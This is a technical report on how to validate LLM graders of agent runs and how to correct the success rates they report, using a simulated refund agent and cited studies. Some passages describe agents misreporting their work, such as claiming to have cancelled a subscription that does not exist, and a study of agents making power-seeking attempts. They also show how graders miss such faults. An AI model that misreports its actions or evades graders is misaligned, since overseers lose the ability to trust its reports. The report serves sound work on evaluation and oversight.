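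Before using the model's verdicts as reference labels, the company should check both those verdicts and ordinary five-minute reviews against labels from two specialists who have the full record and plenty of time. If each specialist spends 30 minutes on a run, labeling 100 runs would take 100 hours, about three weeks of the current review budget. The runs should include enough failures to measure both kinds of error. The company should compare results separately for each criterion, because the model may be better than a hurried reviewer at judging amounts and worse at judging disputed damage.

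## Measuring how accurate a grader is

Once the refund company has reference labels it trusts, it can test a grader against them, though finding enough failed runs is the hard part. The company freezes the grader, runs it on labeled cases it didn't use to write the grader's prompt, and calculates sensitivity and specificity with a margin of error for each. It then repeats the calculation for different types of task, lengths of run and versions of the agent.

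### Freezing the grader and holding labels back

A grader's measured error rates apply only to the exact combination of model version, prompt, supplied records and software that was tested. Even the software that runs the model can matter. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a study of graders for a simulated refund desk, tested the same model, prompts and settings on two versions of that software. One grader gave the same verdict both times on only 289 of 400 runs, while another, which saw more of each run, did so on 392. The company should therefore record the whole combination and treat a change to any part as a new grader.

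The labels used for the final measurement of a grader's accuracy have to be kept separate from those used to write its prompt. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a procedure for practitioners, takes the prompt's examples from 10–20% of the labels, uses another 40–45% to improve the prompt, and saves the rest for a single final test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also requires separate labels for tuning and measuring, and recommends drawing the measuring labels at random.

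The final test needs separate examples because a prompt can score well by luck on the examples used to choose it. Suppose developers try ten prompts on the same 40 failures, and each prompt has a true specificity of 0.70. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 0.81 by chance. The final test has the same problem if the developers look at its results, edit the prompt and test again.

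skills.sh suggests about 100 labels per type of failure, half of them fails, and tuning until both rates exceed 90%. That leaves roughly 20 fails for the final test. If the grader rejects 18 of them, its specificity could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.99. A test of this size can expose a terrible grader, but it can't separate a mediocre one from an excellent one.

### What 400 labels can show

A random sample of 400 refund runs contains about 360 good runs and 40 failures. If the grader passes 95% of the good runs and rejects 70% of the failures, the 95% margins of error are:

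sensitivity: 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 360) = 0.023

specificity: 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40) = 0.142

The company knows the sensitivity to about ±2 points but the specificity only to ±14, so the grader could be passing from about 1,600 to 4,400 of the day's 10,000 failures. Narrowing the margin on specificity to ±5 points would require about 323 failures, which would take eight weeks of random reviews to collect.

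This formula is also unreliable near 0 and 1. If a grader rejects all 20 of 20 failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, although an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from 0.83 to 1. With even fewer labels, the estimate itself can become unusable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one specificity from three labels, and using it to correct four rates made three of them negative.

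### Finding more failures

Rejected runs alone are no help, because the grader has caught every failure among them and its specificity there would be 1. The earlier stratified sample of 400 runs has a milder form of the problem. It contained 63 failures among the rejected runs and 10 among the passed ones, which suggests a specificity of 63/73, or 0.86. The weights used earlier for that sample correct this:

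63 × 774 / (63 × 774 + 10 × 2,093) = 0.70

The margin of error is still about ±13 points, even though the sample has 73 failures instead of 40. The estimate depends heavily on the ten failures that the grader passed.

Selecting runs without using the grader's verdict helps more. Before release, the company can run the agent on tasks with known answers until a program has confirmed several hundred failures. In live traffic, reversed decisions and mismatches with the ledger point to likely failures. The specificity measured on these runs applies only to the kinds of failure these methods find.

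Lee and colleagues derive an approximate split of labels for the case where the company wants the most precise corrected success rate. If p is the share of runs that the grader passes:

failed runs / good runs ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the refund grader, the ratio of failures to good runs should be 0.32, so 400 labels should include about 97 failures and 303 good runs. This is only a rough guide, because the approximation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, and this grader's specificity is 0.70. Still, 97 failures is more than twice as many as random sampling would supply.

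Adding failures of the same kind leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged on average, but it changes the other statistics:

| | Live traffic, 90% good | Test set, 50% good |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Raw agreement | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Passed runs that are good (precision) | 96.6% | 76.0% |
| Rejected runs that are real failures | 61% | 93% |

The last row depends on how common failures are. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested graders on a set in which most runs contained an error. If only 5% of real runs contained one, 63% of the best grader's rejections would be correct, and at 1%, 25% would be.

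### Accuracy by type of failure, length and version

A grader's overall specificity can hide a type of failure that it almost never detects. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested graders on 292 runs by web-browsing agents. With the fault as the positive, the language-model graders had F1 scores of 84–90% for needless repetition but only 27–34% for unintended side effects. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the second range is rough. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which studied agents that operate computers, also found that side effects were the hardest type of failure for all its main graders. These results support using a program to check that the refund agent changed nothing else in the account.

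Graders are also less accurate on long runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three graders on AgentRewardBench. Their sensitivity, the share of successful runs they passed, was 84–88% on the shortest third of the runs and 18–48% on the longest. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) reports that accuracy was stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several graders did worse than chance.

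Ameur and colleagues warn that length may not be the cause, since long runs often involve harder tasks. In the human-labeled collection in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), failed runs were markedly longer than successful ones. Difficulty certainly matters, as results on a harder set of runs show. *OSReward* also has a hard subset of 284 runs, mostly ones its annotators had disagreed on. The best of 27 models graded less than 70% of these correctly, and the average was 52%. A company that drops disputed runs from its calibration set will therefore overestimate its grader's accuracy.

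The agent's version can matter even more. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three fixed graders assess code patches from 35 agents on 250 software problems, with the projects' own tests as the reference. The specificity of one grader, GPT-6 Sol, ranged from 0.31 to 0.98 across the agents, with a median of 0.60. On the same tasks, the graders passed failing patches from the stronger half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Better agents may make more convincing mistakes, although Li shows only an association. The graders saw only the patch, and the extremes of the specificity range are uncertain because some agents had few failures.

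Upgrading the agent can therefore make the grader less accurate, even if the grader stays the same. When Li corrected a new version's score using the grader's error rates on the old version, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The refund company therefore needs new labels for each major version of its agent.

A team can't measure a grader's accuracy for every combination of factors such as run length, task and tool use. If a week of random reviews finds 40 failures and the team divides them among three lengths of run, each group has about 13, and the margin of error on the grader's accuracy is ±25 points. Ameur and colleagues simulated a split into 48 groups by length, task and tool use, and required at least five good and five failed runs in each. With 600 labels, the groups that met this standard covered only 21% of the runs to be graded. With 4,800,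 they covered 80%. It makes more sense to choose a few groups in advance and combine several weeks of labels while the agent and grader stay the same. After ten weeks, the three length groups would each have a margin of about ±8 points.

### Placing known faults in correct runs

Software engineers have long tested their tests by putting bugs into working programs and counting how many the tests catch. A company can test a grader the same way, by introducing one error into a correct run and checking whether the grader rejects it. The company doesn't need a human to label the altered run because it knows what it changed.

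Mohammadi's study does this in four steps:

1. A simulated support desk provides seven tools, a written procedure and six kinds of case, including full refunds, restocking fees and orders that already had a refund. The desk allows mistakes, so the payment tool will issue a refund without an eligibility check.
2. A scripted agent handles each case correctly. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and replies. An automated test confirms that every run follows the rules and ends in the right outcome.
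3. A program changes one step and replays the run in a fresh copy of the desk, so every tool result comes from the desk itself.
4. The grader judges the faulty run and its clean original separately.

The test set had 400 runs: 100 clean runs and 50 with each of six types of fault. Mohammadi treats a fault as the positive, so the paper's recall is the share of faulty runs that the grader rejects, which is specificity in this report's terms, and the paper's false-alarm rate is one minus sensitivity.

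A high rejection rate on faulty runs proves little if the grader rejects many clean runs too. Paired discrimination allows for this:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs rejected − share of their clean originals rejected

The measure is Youden's J, calculated on matched pairs of faulty runs and their originals. A perfect grader scores 1, and a grader that flags both at the same rate scores 0.

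The table compares two graders that use the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. One received only the request and the final reply, and judged whether the reply resolved the case. The other received the whole run and instructions to check each step. The number in brackets is paired discrimination.

| Fault | Reply changes? | Request and reply only | Whole run, each step checked |
|---|---|---|---|
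| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds more than the authorized amount | No | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

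For the first four faults, the reply-only grader received the same text as for the clean original, so it couldn't have detected them. It rejected 34–76% of these runs because it often rejected clean runs too. It rejected 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs with an expired refund window, a non-refundable item or the wrong customer. The last two of these four faults occur only when a refund is due, which is why they looked the easiest to detect.

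Ordinary Youden's J would have overstated the reply-only grader's accuracy on invisible faults. The grader rejected 54.5% of the runs with those faults and passed 67% of all clean runs, which gives a J of about 0.2, but the true value is 0. The estimate is too high because the faulty runs contained more refund cases than the clean ones, a difference that pairing removes.

The second grader rejected all 200 runs with invisible faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It needed both the extra information and part of the instruction to do this. In a later test, the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, and its paired discrimination on the invisible faults fell to 0.69. A grader's rejection rate on faulty runs also needs to be compared with its rate on clean runs. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rejected 99% of the faulty runs but also every clean run.

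Even when it checked the agent's steps, the larger model missed most of the invented promises in the replies. It caught only 9 of 50, and eight of those were the same apology offering a voucher. It rejected only 1 of the 42 runs with the other three promises. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The grader approved all six steps and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. A separate prompt to check whether the reply is true, like the one suggested earlier for the refund agent, might catch these promises, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

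Mohammadi also warns that 100 clean runs are too few to certify a grader as a production gate. With no wrongful rejections in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The refund company has 90,000 good runs a day, so the gate could wrongly stop more than 3,200 of them. If 5% of runs were faulty, the share of rejections that were correct could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. About 3,700 clean runs without a wrongful rejection would lower that upper limit to 0.1%. A script can easily produce that many, but real agents' replies vary more, so the company should also test the grader on real good runs.

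### Seeded faults and real failures

The main limit of this method is that seeded faults may not resemble the agent's own. Mohammadi let a language model handle 60 cases in place of the script. The rule checker found 13 failures, all because the agent had stopped too early. A grader with the step-checking prompt caught only 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of the 50 early stops the script had seeded. The seeded runs ended with a message promising to get back to the customer, but in the seven failures the grader missed, the agent's reply sounded as if the case had been resolved.

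Thirteen failures is a small sample, and the same model acted as agent and grader. But the difference between 88% and 46% is large enough that a company shouldn't use specificity measured on seeded faults as its estimate for live traffic.

Seeded faults may still be good for comparing systems. *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents that diagnose faults in data systems, compared seeded faults with ten real incidents. The two sets shared no families of fault, yet the models ranked in the same order on both.

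One improvement is to plant faults in real runs. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs, 137 from agents working with simulated medical records and the rest from scripts. A program copied these runs and added one of eight kinds of error to each copy, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check, which produced 416 faulty runs. Another 60 runs had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check that the graders weren't just reacting to the editing.

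Six graders averaged about 0 on paired discrimination when given only the final answer and 0.75 when given the full run. Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect, at 0.45, similar to the weakness on invented promises. Ghafouri read 40 of the graders' "safe" verdicts and found nine whose explanations mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. A clearer instruction about what must count as a failure might fix those nine.

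Faults written by a language model need more checking. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a model edited 16 agent transcripts so that each would break a rule, and people then had to correct 14 of them.

The refund company's best source of planted faults is probably its own list of confirmed failures. It can plant the same errors in recent correct runs, replay those runs in a test system so that no customer gets paid twice, and have a specialist read a sample. It should report the grader's results on planted faults separately from its results on real failures. If the grader catches nearly all the planted examples of a fault but only half of the real ones, the planted ones are too easy.

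### Whether the verdict stays the same

Stability tests change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes. The simplest test is to grade the same runs twice. Ghafouri's graders gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time. When two verdicts on one run differ, at least one must be wrong, so at least 3.3% of all the verdicts were wrong. Even a perfectly consistent grader could still be inaccurate.

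*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine leading models by repeating the question, adding random characters to the prompt and swapping the order of two arguments. On average, these changes altered 2–9% of a model's verdicts. The test cases were ones on which models were likely to be uncertain, so the rate on ordinary refunds may be lower. Layout can also matter. Dev and colleagues changed blank lines, spacing or indentation on three benchmarks, and on two of them the graders scored worst on these layout tests, though each test used only about ten examples.

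KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, tests order, length and language together. A program damages a good answer, for instance by removing sentences or changing numbers, and the grader chooses between the original and the damaged version. It sees each pair in both orders. In some pairs the program pads the answer with repeated sentences, so the worse answer is also the longer one. KC ran the test on a small, compressed model, Qwen2.5-7B:

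| Language | Chose the original | Same choice in both orders | Chose the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

In Swahili, swapping the order changed the choice about half the time. The test used only ten original answers per language, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, the padding results for English and Hindi come from 3 and 10 errors in 40 judgments. KC also describes nine ways to damage an agent's run, such as inserting an invented tool call, but reports no results for them.

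The refund grader reads one run at a time, so the order of two answers matters only when the company compares versions of the agent. To test for order effects in daily grading, the company could change the order of the policy, ledger and transcript in the prompt. To test for length effects, it could add harmless, irrelevant tool results to runs it has already labeled. This makes the runs longer without making the task harder, whereas naturally long runs may also involve harder tasks.

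To check whether a grader is equally accurate across languages, the company could translate the same good and faulty runs and measure both error rates in each language. *WorldBench* (2026), which tested agents in eight combinations of language and region, reported more encouraging results than those for Swahili. Its three graders agreed on 94.1% of the items and ranked the agents in the same order as people did. But a grader can rank agents correctly and still miss more failures in one language than in others, which would leave customers who write in that language with more undetected mistakes.

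## Correcting the reported success rate for grader error

The refund dashboard shows a pass rate of 88.5%, although 90% of the runs are good. If the company has measured its grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can recover the 90% figure from the 88.5% with simple arithmetic. But the corrected rate can be less precise than an estimate made directly from the human labels used to measure the grader, and it can be badly wrong if those labels came from a different agent's runs.

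### From the true rate to the reported rate and back

The runs that a grader passes are the good runs it recognizes and the failures it misses. If θ is the true success rate, q1 the sensitivity and q0 the specificity, the expected reported rate is:

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

For the refund agent, this is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885. Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line, with Youden's J as its slope:

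p = (1 − q0) + θ·J

An agent that failed every time would still show a pass rate of 30%. Because J is 0.65 here, a fall in the true rate from 90% to 80% lowers the rate on the dashboard by only 6.5 points, to 82%. If the company set an alarm for a 10-point drop on the dashboard, the true rate could fall by 15 points without triggering it.

The reported rate equals the true success rate θ only when θ is (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1), which is 85.7% for this grader. The reported rate is too low when θ is above that value and too high when θ is below it. For example, an agent that succeeded half the time would have a reported rate of 62.5%.

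Grading more runs doesn't fix this. With 100,000 verdicts a day, the sampling error is only ±0.2 points, so an ordinary confidence interval runs from 88.3% to 88.7% and excludes the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the grader's two kinds of error cancel.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

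θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

For the refund agent, (0.885 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 0.585 / 0.65 = 0.90.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If the dashboard showed 96%, the corrected rate would be 101.5%. Software usually caps this at 100%, but the company should treat a result above 100% as a warning. A grader that passes 95% of good runs can't pass 96% of all runs, except by chance, so its error rates have probably changed since the company measured them.

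The correction estimates the success rate that the people who supplied the labels would have reported if they had labeled every run, so their labeling errors also affect it. If reviewers mislabel 6% of refund runs at random, they would call 85.2% of the runs good. The corrected rate would then be about 85.2%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 88.5%.

### Why human labels alone can be more precise

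Suppose the company estimates both error rates from 400 random labels, about 360 on good runs and 40 on failures. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. If the grader has scored so many runs that the sampling error in p is negligible, it is:

variance = [(1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here m0 is the number of labeled failures and m1 the number of labeled good runs. For the refund grader:

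- specificity term: 0.10² × 0.70 × 0.30 / 40 = 0.0000525
- sensitivity term: 0.90² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 360 = 0.0001069
- sum divided by 0.65²: 0.000377
- 95% half-width: 1.96 × √0.000377 = 0.038

The corrected rate is therefore 90% ± 3.8 points. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the sensitivity, even though the company knows it to within about 2 points and the specificity only to within 14. Nine in ten runs are good, so an error in the sensitivity affects far more runs than an equal error in the specificity. Collecting extra failures therefore helps only a little. The best possible split of 400 labels, 76 failures and 324 good runs, narrows the interval to ±3.6 points.

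For small label sets, Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding two imaginary verdicts, one right and one wrong, to each group of labels. This prevents a grader that happens to make no mistakes on 10 labeled failures from appearing to have a perfectly known specificity. With 400 labels, the adjustment hardly changes the interval, which runs from 86.0% to 93.8%.

The company could also ignore the grader and report the share of its 400 labeled runs that people judged good. The half-width would then be 2.9 points, as in the earlier simple random sample. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than this, despite using hundreds of thousands of additional grader verdicts, because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. It makes no direct use of the fact that 360 of the 400 labeled runs were good.

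Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the correction works better than human labels alone. When humans label a large random sample, the condition amounts to a squared correlation above 0.5 between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. The refund grader doesn't meet it, at 0.37. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 0.93 on both to meet it.

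They then tested seven models as graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None met the condition, although stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers. People's preferences between answers are partly a matter of taste, so a grader that compares refund amounts with a ledger may well do better.

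The correction can also make results worse, because it reduces bias but adds variance. Lee and colleagues used 10% of the Arena votes for calibration and ranked six models by their estimated win rates. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the raw win rates never produced the right order in 100 random splits, and the corrected ones did in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates were right in 86 splits and the corrected ones in 46. The raw order was already good, so the correction mostly added noise. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, the corrected rates produced the right order in 75 splits and the raw ones in 61.

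### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method published in *Science* in 2023, makes fuller use of the labels. It starts with the grader's pass rate on all the traffic and subtracts the grader's average error on the labeled runs:

PPI estimate = p − (p_c − h)

Here h is the share of labeled runs that people judged good, and p_c is the share of labeled runs that the grader passed. The company doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

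PPI++, a later refinement, adds a weight λ (lambda) that determines how far to rely on the grader:

PPI++ estimate = h + λ(p − p_c)

The difference p − p_c shows how the labeled sample compares with the rest of the traffic. Suppose people judge 356 of the 400 labeled runs good (89%), and the grader passes 350 of them (87.5%). The grader passes 88.5% of all runs, so the sample seems to contain slightly too many failures, and the estimate should be somewhat higher than 89%. If the grader has scored very many runs, the weight that gives the smallest variance is:

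λ = θ(1 − θ)·J / [p(1 − p)]

For the refund grader, this is 0.0585 / 0.1018, or 0.57. The estimate is then 89% + 0.57 × 1 point, or 89.6%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is the same formula with λ = 1/J. With λ = 0, the formula gives the human labels alone. One variance formula therefore covers all four methods when the labels are a random sample of m runs:

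variance = [θ(1 − θ) − 2λ·θ(1 − θ)·J + λ²·p(1 − p)] / m

For the refund agent, this is (0.0900 − 0.1170λ + 0.1018λ²) / 400. The last column of the table shows each method applied to the sample with 356 good runs.

| Method | λ | Value in brackets | 95% half-width | Estimate from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.0900 | ±2.9 points | 89.0% |
| PPI++ | 0.57 | 0.0564 | ±2.3 points | 89.6% |
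| PPI | 1 | 0.0748 | ±2.7 points | 90.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.54 | 0.1509 | ±3.8 points | 90.5% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator relies on the grader too heavily. It multiplies differences in the grader's pass rates by 1/J, so a one-point difference becomes 1.54 points, even though most of it may be chance. As J approaches zero, 1/J grows without limit, whereas the weight PPI++ gives the grader shrinks to zero, so its estimate uses only the human labels.

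Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ranking holds beyond the example. If the labels are a large random sample and the grader is better than chance but imperfect, PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For pass/fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance that any standard estimator can achieve without further information about the runs. Scores from 1 to 5 may need more than a single weight, and Chen and colleagues get narrower intervals for them by estimating the average human score separately for each score the grader can give.

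Sampling passed and rejected runs in proportion to their numbers also gave ±2.3 points, and the best split of reviews between the two groups gave ±2.1. Stratifying uses the grader's verdicts to draw the sample. PPI++ uses the same verdicts after the sample is drawn, so it adds nothing if the company has already stratified by verdict.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair and 10% of the votes used as labels. Across two graders, the average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27–0.30 for PPI++, 0.35–0.44 for PPI and 0.76–0.96 for the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which is almost the entire range from 0 to 1. These graders were much weaker than the refund grader, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The comparison does not include intervals calculated from the human labels alone, but the usual formula gives a width of 0.24–0.26 for 41 to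 49 labels. PPI++ was therefore much better than the Rogan–Gladen estimator here, but no better than using the human labels without the grader.

### If the success rate changes after labeling

So far, the labels have come from the same period as the graded runs. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because labels are expensive and a team may have to reuse old ones. Suppose the refund company labeled 400 runs when the true rate was 90%. The rate then falls to 80%, the grader's error rates stay the same, and the dashboard drops to 82%. On average, the old labels would lead to these estimates:

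| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 90% | 90.0% | +10.0 points |
| PPI++ | 90% + 0.57 × (82% − 88.5%) | 86.3% | +6.3 points |
| PPI | 90% + (82% − 88.5%) | 83.5% | +3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 90% + 1.54 × (82% − 88.5%) | 80.0% | 0 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator's heavy weight makes it imprecise but also lets it recover the whole drop in the pass rate. PPI++ treats part of that drop as chance variation in the labeled sample, which is reasonable when the labels and the graded runs come from the same traffic but wrong here, because they come from different traffic.

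Lee and colleagues therefore disagree with Chen and colleagues mostly about which situation is typical. Chen and colleagues assume current labels from a random sample and leave changes over time to future work. Lee and colleagues assume that the grader errs at the same rates before and after the change. A company that labels a fresh random sample every week meets the assumptions behind PPI++ for its weekly figure.

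The assumption of constant error rates can easily fail. When the refund grader's specificity fell to 0.60 in the earlier case, the success rate on the dashboard rose to 89.5%. Correcting that rate with the old specificity would give 91.5%, increasing the error from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Li's corrections for new versions of coding agents were wrong for the same reason.

Even if nothing changes over time, a correction for the overall success rate may be far off for long conversations if the grader errs more often on them. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group and combining the results. A newer method, from *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), adjusts the grader's scores to be accurate across many groups at once. This method can correct only errors that follow a pattern in the information it receives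 about each case.

### One calibration for two agents

Companies often want to know which of two agents is better. It is tempting to measure the grader's error rates on the current agent and use them for a new one too, since this halves the labeling. The specificity then cancels out of the numerator, and the corrected difference between agents A and B is simply:

θ_B − θ_A = (p_B − p_A) / J

When two agents share a calibration, the corrected difference between their scores has the same sign as the raw difference, because J is positive for any useful grader. If the raw scores favor the wrong agent, the correction increases that agent's apparent lead.

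Fiedler found this when comparing two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%, so the true difference (Gemma minus Qwen) was +4.8 points. Another model, Mistral Large, graded both models' reasoning. Fiedler used a third of the 717 questions for calibration. The table gives the estimated difference in points.

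| Method | Labels used | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | None | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | Qwen's answers | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | Both models' answers | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | Both models' answers | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The grader passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction applied Qwen's 99% to both models, so it counted most of Gemma's wrongly rejected answers as real mistakes. This lowered Gemma's estimated accuracy from a raw 69.9% to 24.4%, when its true accuracy was 76.6%. The raw difference between the models was already wrong, and the shared calibration made it 2.6 times as large. The interval did not reveal the problem. With Gemma 4 31B as the grader, the same method estimated a difference of −21.8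 points.

PPI++ got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size threefold, and its interval also excluded the true difference. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the grader's labels gave every estimator little information.

The test was unusually hard because the grader saw only the reasoning, without the final answer, and had to decide whether that reasoning was sound and sufficient. The reference label depended only on the final answer, so if the grader rejected thin reasoning behind a correct answer, that counted as a grading error. A refund grader with access to the ledger should be more accurate, but its J can still differ between agents.

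Fiedler recommends measuring J for each agent and reporting the difference, ΔJ, with a confidence interval. In the biology test, ΔJ was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), which clearly ruled out a shared calibration. A shared calibration can still give a wrong result when the interval includes zero, as it did on mathematics questions. The two models were almost equally accurate there, with a true difference of +0.3 points, but the shared calibration estimated the difference at −8.9 points (interval −15.6 to −3.0). PPI++ with separate calibrations estimated it at −0.7 points, with an interval that included the true value.

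The refund company could make the same mistake when it tests a new version of its agent. Suppose the old version succeeds in 90% of cases and the new one in 88%, but the new version's failures are more convincing and the grader's specificity on them is 0.50. The dashboard shows 88.5% for the old version and 89.6% for the new one. Correcting both figures with the old error rates gives 90% and 91.7%. The company would conclude that the new version is 1.7 points better, when it is 2 points worse.

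Some researchers use one calibration for several models. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven models on a total of 2,800 system-administration tasks and used a model grader to look for unnecessary attempts to gain power or resources. The grader flagged 51 runs, and people confirmed 40 of them. They then applied Lee and colleagues' correction with one pair of error rates for all seven models, which subtracts roughly 0.4 percentage points from every model's rate. But they describe Gemini models in particular as producing hallucinations that the grader mistook for power-seeking. If most of the 11 false flags concerned one model, its corrected rate is still too high, and the others' rates are too low.

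The correction also assumed that the grader had missed nothing, because people who checked a sample of the 2,749 unflagged runs agreed with the grader on all of them. But even 300 checks with no misses would be consistent with a miss rate of 1%, or about 27 runs, compared with the 40 confirmed cases. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the behavior is that rare, a few missed runs matter more than the rest of the correction.

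### How few labels are enough

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* presents evalstats, a software package that applies PPI++ to small evaluations. The package will not correct results with fewer than 15 human labels per agent or other condition, and it recommends at least 30. With very few labels, the estimate of λ is unreliable, so the package pulls it toward a more stable value and accounts for the remaining uncertainty.

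These are minimums for the statistics to work, and a refund company would need many more labels for a useful answer. With 30 labels, the PPI++ confidence interval would extend about 8.5 points on either side of the estimate. A random sample of 30 refund runs contains three failures on average, and a sample of 15 contains none about a fifth of the time. With 30 labels and this grader, there is also about a one in ten chance that the grader and the reviewers would agree on every labeled run, and PPI would then treat the grader as perfect. The paper suggests adding two invented disagreements, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

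The package's documentation of its tests also gives a way to decide whether a grader is worth using. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones, m labels among N graded runs are worth about:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

With ρ² = 0.37, the refund company's 400 weekly labels are worth about 640 when it combines them with the verdicts on all 700,000 runs. That saves about 20 hours of reviewing a week. The paper recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a grader below 0.2, because the gain is close to zero. The refund grader falls just short of 0.4, but the company has already paid for its verdicts, so using them here costs nothing extra. A company that had to buy verdicts just for this purpose might spend more than it saved.

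Model scores can need correction even when they agree well with human ratings. The same paper analyzed 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The human ratings showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six model graders had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human ratings, which researchers often describe as "substantial agreement". Yet a standard test on the raw model scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), because the graders had rated one topic too generously. With 30 human labels per topic, a PPI correction removed the false result (p = 0.31).

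In simulations with rating scales, the risk of such false findings was highest at agreement of about 0.80–0.90, probably because a consistent grader makes little random error, so even a small bias toward one group looks statistically significant. For pass/fail verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81, 37% of tests still found a difference that didn't exist.

### Choosing an estimator

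The choice depends mainly on where the labels came from:

| Situation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Recent random labels on the current agent, and ρ² of at least 0.2 | PPI++ |
| Recent random labels, but ρ² below 0.2 | Human labels alone |
| Labels stratified by the grader's verdict | Human labels, weighted by their chance of selection |
| Same agent and grader, but the success rate may have moved since labeling | Rogan–Gladen, if there is evidence that the error rates still hold |
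| Labels that deliberately include extra failures | Rogan–Gladen, if those failures resemble the ones in live traffic |
| Comparison of two agents | PPI++ with separate labels for each agent |
| Fewer than 15 labels, a new agent without labels of its own, or old labels and a J that could be near zero | No corrected rate |

For the refund agent, PPI++ on the weekly random sample is the best default. The Rogan–Gladen estimator is useful between samples, for example to judge whether a sudden drop on the dashboard is large enough to investigate. If the dashboard falls to 82%, the true success rate has likely dropped to 80%, and the company can act on that estimate and collect new labels to confirm it.

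The company should choose the correction method before it sees the results. The four methods gave success rates between 89.0% and 90.5% on the same 400 labels, so a team that picked the most favorable one could raise its reported rate by up to 1.5 points without improving the agent. The company should publish every rate with the method, the number of labels, the period they came from, and a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the labels and the graded runs.

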